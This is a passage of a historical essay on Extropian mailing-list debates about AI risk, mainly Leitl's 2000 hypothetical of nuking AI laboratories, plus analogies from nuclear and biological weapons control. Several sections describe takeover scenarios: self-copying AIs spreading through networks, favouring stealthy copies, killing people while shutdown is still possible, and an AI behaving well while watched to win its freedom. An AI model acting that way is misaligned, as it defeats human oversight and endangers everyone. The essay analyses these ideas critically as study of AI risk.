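In announcing the result, ITIF (2016) admitted that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, but complained that he had also talked about "summoning the demon". Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported that the foundation did not consider either man really a Luddite but accused them of "feverish hand-wringing". The foundation thus gave an award for holding back technology to someone who was funding its progress,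 because it disliked his forecast. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the awards "dumb". An award also does not show that a forecast is mistaken, which was Atkins's complaint about labels in 2002.

Yudkowsky, who had used Luddites as stock villains in 1999, was himself grouped with them by 2024. In arguing to den Otter that survival is not part of every rational goal, he had imagined a lover of human pleasure who dies in a raid on the "Luddite Anti-Wireheading Headquarters". (Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly.) Lamont (2024), in *Robot Wars*, a feature in the Guardian Weekly, set out to meet "a small but growing band of luddites, doomsayers, disruptors" and other sceptics, and found Yudkowsky the most pessimistic. The feature's introduction placed him among "neo-luddite experts", along with workers worried about their future.

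The workers have a better historical claim to the name, since the Luddites were also defending their livelihoods. Yudkowsky still doesn't oppose technology in general, but he has moved closer to machine-breaking. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he favours a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. His plan relies on governments to destroy the machines, while the Luddites faced a government that sent soldiers to protect machines in 1812.

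Some critics of AI have adopted the name, as Chellis Glendinning did in 1990. Nick Hilton, another of the Guardian's sceptics, hosts a podcast called The Ned Ludd Radio Hour, according to Slashdot's *'Luddite' Tech-Skeptics See Bad AI Outcomes for Labor*. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky wants to bring neo-Luddism into public debate. In *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2024), he argued that regulating AI is not enough, and that a neo-Luddite might ask why rich societies still try to maximise growth when they already produce enough for everyone to live comfortably.

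Most of this new sympathy concerns work. The programmer Simon Willison had thought it unfair to compare people with Luddites until an article about the original movement changed his mind. In *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of AI*, he was struck by the knitting machines that let one employee do the work of many with less skill, because he saw something similar starting to happen in a surprising range of professions. A writer in Prospect described the Luddites as "savvy labour activists" who chose carefully which machines to attack. He thought it was easy to make a neo-Luddite case against language models, whose makers had trained them on material that included his own years of online writing, but he was also excited about using one of these tools in his work. He clearly objects to one use of one technology, and he presents that kind of Luddism favourably.

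The old Extropians now tend to say "doomers" instead of "Luddites". In January 2026, about a quarter of a century after their arguments on the mailing list, More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI. The Mindplex report on the debate, written by a self-described member of the "hardline pro-AI camp", describes a growing tension between transhumanists and "doomers". This word is more accurate than "Luddites" because it refers to what people expect from AI, not how they feel about machines. It is still a label, but the report also responds to Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's AI systems, so building a superintelligence in the same way would kill everyone. Its author replies that every sufficiently complex system, including a human being, is probably opaque to some degree. That is true, but no human being has ever been powerful enough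 to kill everyone else without help.

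## The 2000 argument over destroying AI laboratories

On 29 September 2000 Eugene Leitl told the Extropians that he would use nuclear weapons on a laboratory that was about to build a dangerous AI. The remark was hypothetical, but it set off about ten days of argument. Many members opposed even a legal ban on AI, and they now had to explain why violence would be wrong if the alternative might be everyone's death.

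### Why Leitl feared bred AI

The argument grew out of a thread about why an AI would want to be friendly. J. R. Molloy thought people could breed friendliness into it. Programmers would copy one AI into millions, let the copies compete to reproduce, and delete any that showed signs of unfriendliness. Molloy argued that by the time the AIs were cleverer than people, generations of culling would have made them more trustworthy than any human being.

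On 6 September Leitl replied that cooperation evolves only when two parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and both gain from it. He thought a superintelligence would gain about as much from humanity as people gain from an ant colony three streets away, so it would be either hostile or indifferent. He also had no idea how anyone could supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would turn hostile in any situation. He asked whether Molloy had never been bitten by a sick or maltreated dog, even though people have bred dogs to be friendly.

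Leitl also argued that nobody could contain an advanced AI, because its unpredictability was what made it useful. If a simple program could predict the AI's answers, he reasoned, that program could do the AI's work. This argument is incomplete, because an AI can give unpredictable answers and still have a predictable goal. Nobody can predict a good chess program's next move, for example, but its goal is to win. Leitl also needed to show that a bred AI would have unpredictable or dangerous goals, and he relied on evolution for that.

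On 27 September Leitl told Molloy that only the first AI to start improving itself would matter, because it would wipe out its competitors however carefully people had bred them. Leitl expected it to spread through the network by making slightly altered copies of itself. The copies would multiply much faster than anyone could add computers, so they would soon compete for space, and those best at seizing it would survive. System administrators would try to hunt the copies down, which would favour stealthy and cunning ones.

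Leitl thought the AIs would probably kill all people as a precaution, and admitted that he would do the same in their place. Samantha Atkins answered that self-improving AIs would soon be too advanced for people to kill, so they would have no reason to kill people. That is a good reply about a mature superintelligence, but Leitl expected the killing to happen earlier, while people could still shut the AIs down.

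This dispute has continued. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would tend to make AIs selfish. *The selfish machine*, a critique co-written by the philosopher Simon Friederich, compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. That is close to Molloy's view. However, the critique also accepts that AIs that reproduced without human supervision, the kind Leitl had in mind, could be very dangerous.

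Leitl didn't think Yudkowsky's plan avoided the problem. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, demanded proof that anyone could predict the growth of a self-improving program as its complexity exploded, or that one piece of code could foresee what another would do in all circumstances. A week later Leitl (2000) credited Yudkowsky with avoiding evolutionary algorithms, but warned that if a program keeps rewriting itself, "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door". The demand for proof would stop most engineering projects, but it was fairer than usual here because Yudkowsky was promising a mind that would stay benevolent after outgrowing its makers.

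Leitl also doubted that people could write a superintelligence by hand, and expected them to breed one or copy the development of the brain. He was right about programming by hand, since developers now train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, though training is not quite the breeding he feared.

### From quarantine to nuclear weapons

Leitl first proposed safety rules. On 29 September he wrote that programs which use evolution to rewrite machine instructions needed regulation, and that enforcement should become more urgent as computers improved. He wanted to outlaw projects that spread such work across home computers. Researchers would have to work in secure, permanently offline buildings. Data could go in but never come out, and staff would destroy old hard drives on the spot with thermite. He wanted similar rules for engineered germs and self-copying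 nanomachines, and thought the best place for that research was far from Earth, in something people could quickly drop into the Sun.

He admitted that these rules would only close some gaps and provide more time. He added that if he knew someone was about to defy a universal moratorium and build a superhuman AI or grey goo "before we're ready for it", he would "nuke him without a second thought".

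A poster who signed as CYMM told Leitl it wouldn't work. CYMM argued that nobody could stop even the people who wrote clumsy computer viruses, and that no government had used such methods against drug producers in the Andes. Leitl might be able to bomb a sovereign state, CYMM wrote, but not 20,000 or so students in dormitories and living rooms around the world.

Leitl conceded that he could not stop them completely, but argued that severe penalties would deter some and that software monitoring network traffic could catch some escaped programs early. On CYMM's other point he insisted, "I would literally nuke individual facilities, if a convincing threat is present." He thought this should be standard procedure for threats to the whole world. He compared himself to the Peacers in Vernor Vinge's novel *The Peace War*. In the novel, the Peacers end war by force and then become tyrants who hold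 back everyone else's technology.

In the first statement, Leitl would be punishing someone who had broken a rule that the whole world had adopted, whereas in the second he needed only a convincing threat, and he did not say whom it had to convince. He seems to have preferred state force. On 5 October Samantha Atkins quoted him as wanting to cull the most dangerous branches of research for a limited time, using "the old legislative/executive thing". But several replies treated him as claiming a private right to kill, and his second statement invited that reading.

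Leitl added conditions on 1 October. Whoever decided had to be really sure, avoid acting in haste, get "second and third and fourth opinions", and remember that waiting too long was also a decision. This was a considerable retreat from his earlier position that no second thought was needed. He accepted that errors were unavoidable. He was glad that nobody on the list was in charge, because they could discuss the problem several decades early and with an open mind.

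He preferred a peaceful remedy. He wrote that six billion eggs were about to hatch in one basket, so people should make it a priority to settle as many of them as possible away from Earth. That required cheap launches, portable ecosystems and large self-copying machines. He thought settlement would make humanity "pretty immune" to grey goo and engineered disease, but admitted that it would not protect anyone from a superintelligence, the danger that had started the argument and that he considered worse than grey goo. He hoped uploading would address the danger from AI.

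Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, wanted realistic ideas for the next 20 years. He thought there would be no space settlements within that time, and no "Turing Police", the fictional force that hunts illegal AIs in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. He also asked how a government could allow useful programs but forbid dangerous ones, and whether it would have to watch every line of code that every hacker typed, at a time when strong encryption was spreading.

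Leitl answered on 3 October that he had no silver bullet, and that what he proposed would be oppressive, nasty and violent, though also responsible. He thought governments should leave AI alone until it came near a threshold of danger, which he tied mainly to available computing power. Because the new threats were small and easy to hide, he expected that enforcement would quite early reach the point where it "breaks more than it accomplishes" and drives people to rebel. This concession seriously weakens his case for bombing, because few methods of enforcement would anger people more.

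Yudkowsky complained that Leitl still had not described what winning would look like. He asked how anyone would get through the dangerous period if AI, nanotechnology and uploading were all illegal, and where they would be afterwards. Leitl did not want to outlaw uploading, but he never explained how long the restrictions would have to last, or how people would develop the hardware for uploads without also making AI easier.

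### "Deliberate murder"

Within hours, Yudkowsky had moved the nuclear remark into its own thread, *Eugene's nuclear threat* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He asked whether Leitl was "so very, very sure" that he knew better than the people running the laboratory. If they understood AI well enough to build one, had worked hard to make it friendly and believed the chances were as good as they would ever get, Yudkowsky asked, would Leitl really bomb them, even though he could not have written the code himself? Yudkowsky also thought that merely talking like this could make life less pleasant for everyone on the list.

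Leitl thought the risk of being wrong was worth taking because the researchers' mistake would do far more harm than his. His would leave "a bunch of dead researchers who wouldn't listen", while theirs would kill humans and aliens on planets across millions of light years.

Yudkowsky did not count harm to aliens, arguing that if one small planet could destroy everyone for millions of light years around, somebody else would already have destroyed Earth. Leitl replied that the destruction might be on its way, moving too fast for anyone to see it coming. Yudkowsky's more important objection was that Leitl had misjudged the harm he would do if he was wrong. If Leitl destroyed an AI that would have protected the world from grey goo, everybody would die. Above all, Yudkowsky wrote, it would be a mistake "that involved deliberate murder".

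Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if everyone adopted Leitl's rule. Under it, he argued, people who destroyed genetically modified crops would have done nothing wrong, except perhaps by failing to bomb Monsanto's headquarters. Anyone who distrusted uploading could kill the people working on it. Yudkowsky could kill Leitl at once, because Leitl might slow down AI in favour of nanotechnology.

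Leitl agreed that others might try to kill him, and thought the question was whether his security was good enough and whether he was sufficiently afraid. He said he had once worked in an animal research facility and had decided that the odds were worth the risks. He rejected the comparison with Monsanto because even the worst accident with modified crops would fall far short of ending the world.

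A threshold of that kind protects farmers and most scientists, but each person who applies it has to decide what is above it, and the people in this argument could not agree. Brian Atkins soon pointed out that Leitl's own field, molecular circuitry, might provide the hardware for the AI Leitl feared. Yudkowsky asked Leitl, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?"

Leitl replied that uploads would need the hardware and that he was not responsible if other people misused it. He compared it to genetic engineering, which can save a girl from leukaemia or give her Ebola. This is a reasonable defence of his work, but an AI researcher would say the same to a man with a bomb, and Leitl had not explained why the man should accept it from him and not from the researcher.

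Samantha Atkins objected that Leitl had reasoned from "nothing but fear", and that this attitude was more poisonous than the thing he feared. Leitl replied by asking what could be more poisonous than the death of nearly everyone. That was a fair answer, because being afraid doesn't make a person wrong. Like him, Atkins wanted above all to prevent those deaths, and she agreed that he was right to be frightened. But she thought frightened people often choose actions that won't get them what they want.

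She also objected that the dead researchers would have been a large part of humanity's hope of something better. She doubted that anyone could limit the emergency to a fixed period, since people would remain vulnerable until all of them had secure backups of themselves. When Leitl suggested finding the few brilliant psychopaths early and locking them up, she replied that sane people also make extremely dangerous decisions. She preferred to exhaust positive means before turning to negative ones, and to keep research open enough for colleagues to notice dangerous work. Bombing laboratories would make research less open, because the remaining researchers would hide.

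### Finney's five assumptions

On 2 October Hal Finney asked how Leitl got from somebody evolving a self-improving AI to the end of the world. Finney listed what he would have to assume:

- that the process would produce an AI at all
- that the AI would not hit a bottleneck as it improved itself
- that it would want to wipe out humans
- that it would succeed
- that this would be a bad thing.

Finney had doubts about all five. He pointed out that decades of work had failed to produce human-level intelligence, though that record has turned out to be a poor guide to later decades. He also thought an AI that reached that level might stall, because cleverer minds are more complicated and their complexity might grow faster than their ability to understand themselves. Molloy found this absurd, arguing that a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. But a smarter brain is also harder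 to improve, and neither of them could know whether the ability or the difficulty would grow faster. Finney added that "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence" and that an AI might find people useful.

The last item on Finney's list, unlike the others, is a moral judgement rather than a forecast. He thought it would be worse to lose humanity to mindless goo than to a curious and more conscious form of life. He argued that people kill less intelligent animals whenever they eat meat, so from a sufficiently distant point of view replacing humanity "may not be entirely evil". He did not say that it should happen. Robin Hanson argued similarly a week later, writing that if one thing must die for another to be born, it is not obvious which to prefer.

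Samantha Atkins thought it was completely obvious. She replied that humanity is itself a curious and expanding form of life, and that thinking faster does not entitle a newcomer to junk its predecessors. She wanted humanity transformed, and considered its destruction "as bad as it gets". She asked what system of values would let a human being step outside humanity and judge its end acceptable. As for eating animals, some people are vegans because they find it barbaric. Finney's comparison is also weak because it describes how people behave towards animals, and anyone who thinks they behave badly will draw the opposite conclusion.

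Finney concluded that Leitl would have to be "awfully sure" of himself to act on such a distant forecast. Detailed pictures of the future make people forget how many other futures are possible. This is good advice, but the list of assumptions supports it less than it seems to.

### The sum, and what defeats it

Leitl never said how many researchers he might have to kill. If the number were 100, in a world of six billion people, destroying the laboratory would save lives on average if the chance that it would otherwise kill everyone were greater than about 1 in 60 million (100 divided by six billion).

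If each of Finney's assumptions has a one in two chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent. That is nearly two million times the break-even value and means an average loss of more than 187 million lives. If the five chances were equal, each would have to be below about 2.8 per cent to bring the combined chance under 1 in 60 million, and Finney did not claim that they were that low.

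CYMM's objection does not refute the calculation either. Even if the danger were spread evenly over 1,000 laboratories and Leitl could destroy only one, he would save about 187,000 lives on average, with the loss of 100.

But the calculation justifies violence so easily that there is reason to distrust it. Hardly anyone can say confidently that a particular biology or nanotechnology laboratory has less than a 1 in 60 million chance of causing a catastrophe, so the same calculation would justify bombing a great many laboratories, including Leitl's. Its error is to assume that the attack would kill 100 people and have no other effect on the future.

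Yudkowsky's point about grey goo corrects this. Suppose that the laboratory has a 3 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 5 per cent chance of building an AI that prevents extinction from some other cause. Destroying it then raises the risk of extinction by two percentage points, which is 120 million lives on average. If the two figures were the other way round, destroying it would save 120 million lives on average. The size of the danger no longer favours the attacker, because six billion lives are at stake whether or not he destroys the laboratory. He has to know which of two small and very uncertain probabilities is larger. Leitl himself wrote on 4 October that a matter like this needed "cold, hard numbers" and could not rest on anybody's intuition, but he had no such numbers.

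The risk of a mistaken attack grows with the number of people able to carry one out. Suppose 20 people could each destroy a laboratory that ought to be left alone, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that none of them attacks is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the laboratory has about a 64 per cent chance of being destroyed. Those who judged correctly cannot undo the mistake. Leitl's extra opinions would help if the attacker had to follow them, but the attacker could also keep asking until he found people who agreed with him.

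The 20 people might also fear different things. In this thread, Leitl feared AI, while Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would come first. If both followed the rule, each would destroy the research that the other considered humanity's best hope. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning against suppressing technologies by law. It is stronger against bombing, because killing researchers, unlike passing a bad law, cannot be reversed.

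Violence can also make the surviving projects more dangerous. Researchers who expect to be bombed will work in secret, hurry, and avoid telling rivals about safety problems. An attack might also start a war, as CYMM suggested when he accused Leitl of "talking about the 'Artilect Wars' all over again".

That phrase came from Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who was trying to evolve artificial brains. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect. In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis predicts that whether to build godlike machines will be the dominant question in world politics later this century. He expects a war that will kill billions of people, between Cosmists, who want to build the machines, and Terrans, who don't. CYMM imagined something more like Vietnam, in which programmers would defend their right "to create God" with religious passion. Leitl replied that he had no taste for war, did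 not like where the logic was leading, and thought there must be "a more constructive way out".

De Garis's forecast is a guess, and few people in the thread would have fitted his two camps. Leitl, for example, opposed building such a machine but wanted to become something similar by uploading. Even so, the risk of war could reverse the result of the calculation. If an attack has a one in five chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, the expected death toll from that war is 200 million, more than the 187 million lives that Leitl would save on the assumptions above.

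The number of people at risk does little by itself to show whether destroying a laboratory would be right. An attacker would also need good evidence that this laboratory was more dangerous than the future without it, and some reason to expect that other people would not respond by making matters worse. None of this proves that destroying a laboratory could never be right.

### Trusting whoever succeeds

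Yudkowsky's alternative was to trust the AI's builders. He thought that one group would build one mind, which would create the Singularity whatever anyone's policy was. In his view, voting and laws make sense when people have to go on living together and can correct their mistakes, but a one-time decision about an engineering problem is best left to the engineer. He was willing to trust the good intentions of any AI programmer who had not shown himself untrustworthy, and the competence of any successful team with "a basic concern with Friendly AI". He named several people other than himself whom he would trust, including Eric Drexler.

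Less than an hour later Yudkowsky corrected himself. He had written that he would trust "to good intentions", but now said that good intentions were not enough without competence, and that he was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about the competence of whoever got there first. He still didn't think he had a choice, because he believed coercion would only make things worse. All he could do, he said, was try to be first himself and write up what he knew about Friendly AI, which he published the next year as *Creating Friendly AI*.

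Hanson noticed that Yudkowsky was being inconsistent. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had rejected EarthWeb, a scheme for guiding decisions through betting markets open to everyone, because the public could be stupid about emotional questions. Now he trusted scientists because they were benevolent, which Hanson called "the Spock theory of who to trust". Hanson argued that if people agreed that scientists knew better, they would not bet against them, and scientists would in effect run the market anyway. Since most people didn't agree, Yudkowsky was imposing a choice on them that they would not make themselves. This is a good criticism of Yudkowsky, but it doesn't make EarthWeb a solution, because a market has trouble pricing the end of the world when nobody who bets on it can collect.

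The word "successful" is a bigger problem, because a team that can build an AI may still know very little about making one friendly. The first team to finish may well be the one that spent least time on safety. Leitl's candidate was de Garis, whose methods he thought most likely to work. He named de Garis, military researchers and people writing evolving network worms as the real dangers. He did not consider the Singularity Institute much of a threat, since it had few resources and had ruled out evolutionary methods, but he asked it to keep its program offline.

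Brian Atkins supplied another test case by forwarding a message from Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel had no big concerns about AI becoming evil for its own reasons, and worried more about evil people using it. He planned to make each Webmind happier when those around it were happy. He had thought about the subject a good deal, and foresaw that one selfish Webmind could take advantage of a compassionate community. But he based his overall optimism on "the intuition of my little human brain". If he had succeeded, everyone would apparently have had to trust him under Yudkowsky's rule. Leitl thought Goertzel's assessment was not nearly good enough, and he was surely right.

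On 2 October Yudkowsky described what he would want to see before letting an AI loose. It would have to show a genuine spirit of friendliness and give reasonable answers in cases its programmers had not specified. It would also have to change its own philosophy or design at least once, without help, and stay friendly. If it then became clearly more altruistic than its programmers and understood altruism better than they did, he asked, "why not go for it?"

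These tests are much better than simple trust, but an AI that wants its freedom has a reason to behave well while people are watching and can still switch it off. One successful change is also weak evidence that a long series will succeed. If each change has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the AI friendly, the chance that it is still friendly after 1,000 changes is about 37 per cent. And the people judging the results would have spent years on the project and would want to be first.

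Others preferred to slow AI development without violence. James Rogers, whom Brian Atkins quoted, wanted strict limits on an AI's computing resources until people had prepared for things to go wrong. A limited AI could still earn a great deal of money, which could help pay for moving people off the planet. Rogers opposed regulation on principle, but did not think good intentions would be enough, since governments and rich people have usually decided how to use what scientists invent. Samantha Atkins hoped that helpful AI tools would build trust step by step. She thought the worst approach was to build a superintelligence in the basement and present it to the world without warning.

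All this depended on how fast an AI would improve. Finney expected progress to be slow and public, leaving society plenty of time to notice the danger and perhaps create its own Turing Police. On 9 October Hanson found it "hard to argue against caution" but believed that AIs would grow slowly enough to learn to return people's kindness. Leitl agreed that kindness would make sense in that case, but thought that if AIs grew fast, people would be no more than scaffolding for them to reabsorb. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated the question of speed again in 2008, in exchanges that fill a book.

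### "Hold the horses"

Leitl told Brian Atkins that the logic of the argument had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold". He did not plan to campaign for it, because he was no good at politics and did not expect the threat to matter for two or three decades. On 4 October he told Yudkowsky that they should agree to disagree, and hoped they were both wrong.

When the subject came up again in April 2001, Leitl was still alarmed but talked about delay. He compared AI research to playing football in a minefield, and wrote that Joy was right. He was asking people to "just hold the horses until we're ready", not to give up AI for ever.

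Yudkowsky answered with the comparison he used against relinquishment in *Creating Friendly AI*, but with different numbers. He compared a fixed 20 per cent risk of extinction with a plan that had a 1 per cent chance of removing all risk and a 99 per cent chance of resulting in a 60 per cent risk. He said he would consider slowing down if Leitl explained why that would reduce the risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it.

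The request was fair, but Yudkowsky had chosen the numbers. If a failed attempt at delay raises the risk from 20 to 60 per cent, the plan needs a two in three chance of success to be worth trying. If failure raises the risk only to 21 per cent, a chance of about one in 20 is enough. Leitl had also asked for a postponement, which can be useful without removing all risk for ever.

Damien Broderick asked Leitl what being "ready" would mean. Leitl answered that it meant making humanity less vulnerable, mostly by uploading people before anyone built a superhuman AI. But he also saw a risk that the first people to upload might grow impatient and refuse to wait for everyone else, in which case "we're dead meat, too". Den Otter had raised the same worry about uploading earlier, and Leitl had no better answer to it.

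The tone was friendlier this time. Anders Sandberg asked Leitl to spell out the assumptions behind his arguments, and Leitl complained that Sandberg was no fun to argue with, because he spotted even the subtler tricks. By 4 May Leitl was leaving the creation of gods to Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Goertzel, and said he was interested only in "incremental patches to the human condition".

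## Whether a dangerous technology can be held back

Yudkowsky and More both argued in 2000 that when responsible people give up a dangerous technology, the worst people get it. Their argument combines three claims: a ban won't stop the work, the work will continue in secret, and the people who then do it will be more dangerous than those who stopped. Some of these claims can be true when others are false. For example, a government can defy a ban openly, and a secret builder may be someone who would have built the technology anyway.

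Neither More nor Yudkowsky offered much history. More wrote one sentence about the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky also mentioned the bomb, and wrote that if the Luddites' regulations, scares and sabotage had "ever accomplished anything, we don't know about it".

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than well-informed people expected, although More thought humanity had failed to stop their spread. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963 he feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). Half a century after 1975, there are nine (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation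 risks*, 2026).

Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons never got them. Philipp Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 that at least explored the idea, 17 that started a weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

The law alone can't explain this. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, since it lacked effective verification and several countries with weapons or weapons programmes stayed out. Fear probably helped, and Kennedy's forecast may have been wrong partly because people believed it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that governments had worried since the 1940s that civilian reactors would lead to bombs, and so took steps to prevent it. On this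 account, a country with reactors has more of the skills needed to build a bomb, but other countries are more likely to discover its weapons programme, and it has more to lose from sanctions.

Countries have also rarely managed to build nuclear weapons in secret. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that South Africa is the only country to have hidden its programme until it succeeded, partly because the great powers could not observe the Southern Hemisphere well. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, and inspections and sanctions followed, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. As for More's hidden groups and Yudkowsky's terrorists, there are no known, widely publicised reports that anyone other than a state has possessed a nuclear weapon, according to *Constitutional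 Law and AI Governance* (2025).

This record counts against More's position but not against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had favoured suppressing proliferation. Nobody stopped the United States, or the Soviet Union after it, from building an atomic bomb. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), one lesson researchers draw from such failures is that a plan that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

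Bomb-making is also unusually hard to hide, as Robert Bradbury pointed out in 1999. And the restraint may not last. SIPRI reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. About 12,187 warheads remain, so someone who thinks one large arsenal is enough to ruin the world could fairly side with More.

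### Biological weapons

Yudkowsky and More would have done better to cite biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the British draft banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty.

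The Politburo set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, in 1973 and 1974 as part of the expanded Soviet programme. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height. The Ministry of Defence probably employed another 15,000. Meanwhile, Western governments closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood the subject. Those governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Iraq also worked in secret, and by its own account had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready by the end of 1990.

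So the ban failed to stop the work, which continued in secret. It is much less clear that American restraint ceded the technology to the Soviet Union, which had started its programme in 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the Soviet programme's expansion to the threats Moscow perceived, to how it made decisions about new weapons, and to biologists who used military needs to get genetic engineering into a backward scientific establishment. All of these would have existed even if Nixon had kept the American programme.

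The Soviet government may not have believed that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. American agencies ran a double agent who told Moscow that the work continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says this may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, while Leitenberg, who interviewed former officials, concluded that it made no difference to the decision. If the deception did matter, the Soviet Union was reacting to an American programme that it thought still existed, which is the opposite of what More's argument requires.

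The United States had also helped the Soviet Union before stopping its own weapons research. Leitenberg found that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the earlier American work, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published details of its weapons. Max More wanted open societies to speed up so that they would have the best defences, but in this case the secretive society copied what the open one had done first.

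Davis and Leitenberg disagree about how much the Soviet Union gained. Davis writes that it had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of this, and says that Soviet bombers could not have reached any of the continental United States except Alaska. He had Soviet documents that no outsider had seen in 1999, so his account is probably better. He also says that in 1990, after nearly two decades of secret effort, the stockpiles still held strains without any genetic modification.

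Wasil and colleagues blame the treaty's lack of verification. The later chemical weapons treaty lets any member request a short-notice inspection that the accused country cannot refuse, though Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining. A defector, not inspectors, first exposed the Soviet program, and a group of political opponents first exposed the Iranian one. This gives some support to Joy's idea that scientists should promise to report forbidden work.

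### Genetic engineering and cloning

In July 1974 a group of prominent molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with voluntary guidelines. These ruled out a few especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites this episode as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions when they aren't sure they can contain a new threat.

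During those months the Soviet Union was creating Biopreparat to make weapons with the new techniques. The pause did not restrain the people it would have been most useful to restrain. But it didn't give them the lead either, because Soviet biology was so far behind that a seven-month delay made little difference. The pause was also easy for the biologists to accept, because their field was small, they gave up little, and they expected to resume.

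Human reproductive cloning is a longer test. After scientists in Scotland announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, many governments outlawed the cloning of people. In his 2000 essay for the Extropy Institute, More complained that President Clinton and other leaders had moved to ban it "with no indication of clear thinking based in science". A company linked to the Raëlian sect announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never proved it, and nobody else has shown that they have cloned a person. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle is probably not purely technical.

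The backlash against human cloning seems to have worked even better than Yudkowsky thought possible in 2001. He could reply that hardly anybody wants a clone, and that a single rogue superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a rogue clinic, which would have produced one baby and a scandal.

### Valuable technologies that people left alone

A fairer comparison would involve something people badly want. The research group AI Impacts has looked for such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers situations where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

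- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have effectively prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers could have deliberately infected volunteers to test Covid vaccines, which might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards and medical custom discouraged it, and the first such trial came after several vaccines already had approval.

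Yudkowsky's remark about regulations that accomplish nothing looks wrong here. The restraint also slowed the technology itself. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and protest cut the number of new plants, and engineers lost the chance to learn from building them. AI Impacts thinks some of this restraint was a bad mistake. That fits the Extropians' complaints about regulators, but not their belief that bans can't work. Bradbury must have thought opponents of technology might succeed, since he blamed them for billions of deaths.

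Small groups had surprising influence. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate scientists, but the norm was insecure enough for one respected person to end it. The editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

The three cases can't be used to estimate how often restraint works, because AI Impacts was looking for examples of it. The group's biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, since most of the gains would have gone to the public rather than to whoever took the risk. AI companies, by contrast, expect to profit. Restraint also varied by country. Italy's ban did not stop France from building reactors, which is fine if the danger is a local accident. But AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, even as much control as governments have over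 nuclear power would not be enough.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because technologies that were held back are easy to forget. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people had thought them inevitable. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and few people have heard of it because nobody built it.

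### The forecasts of 2000

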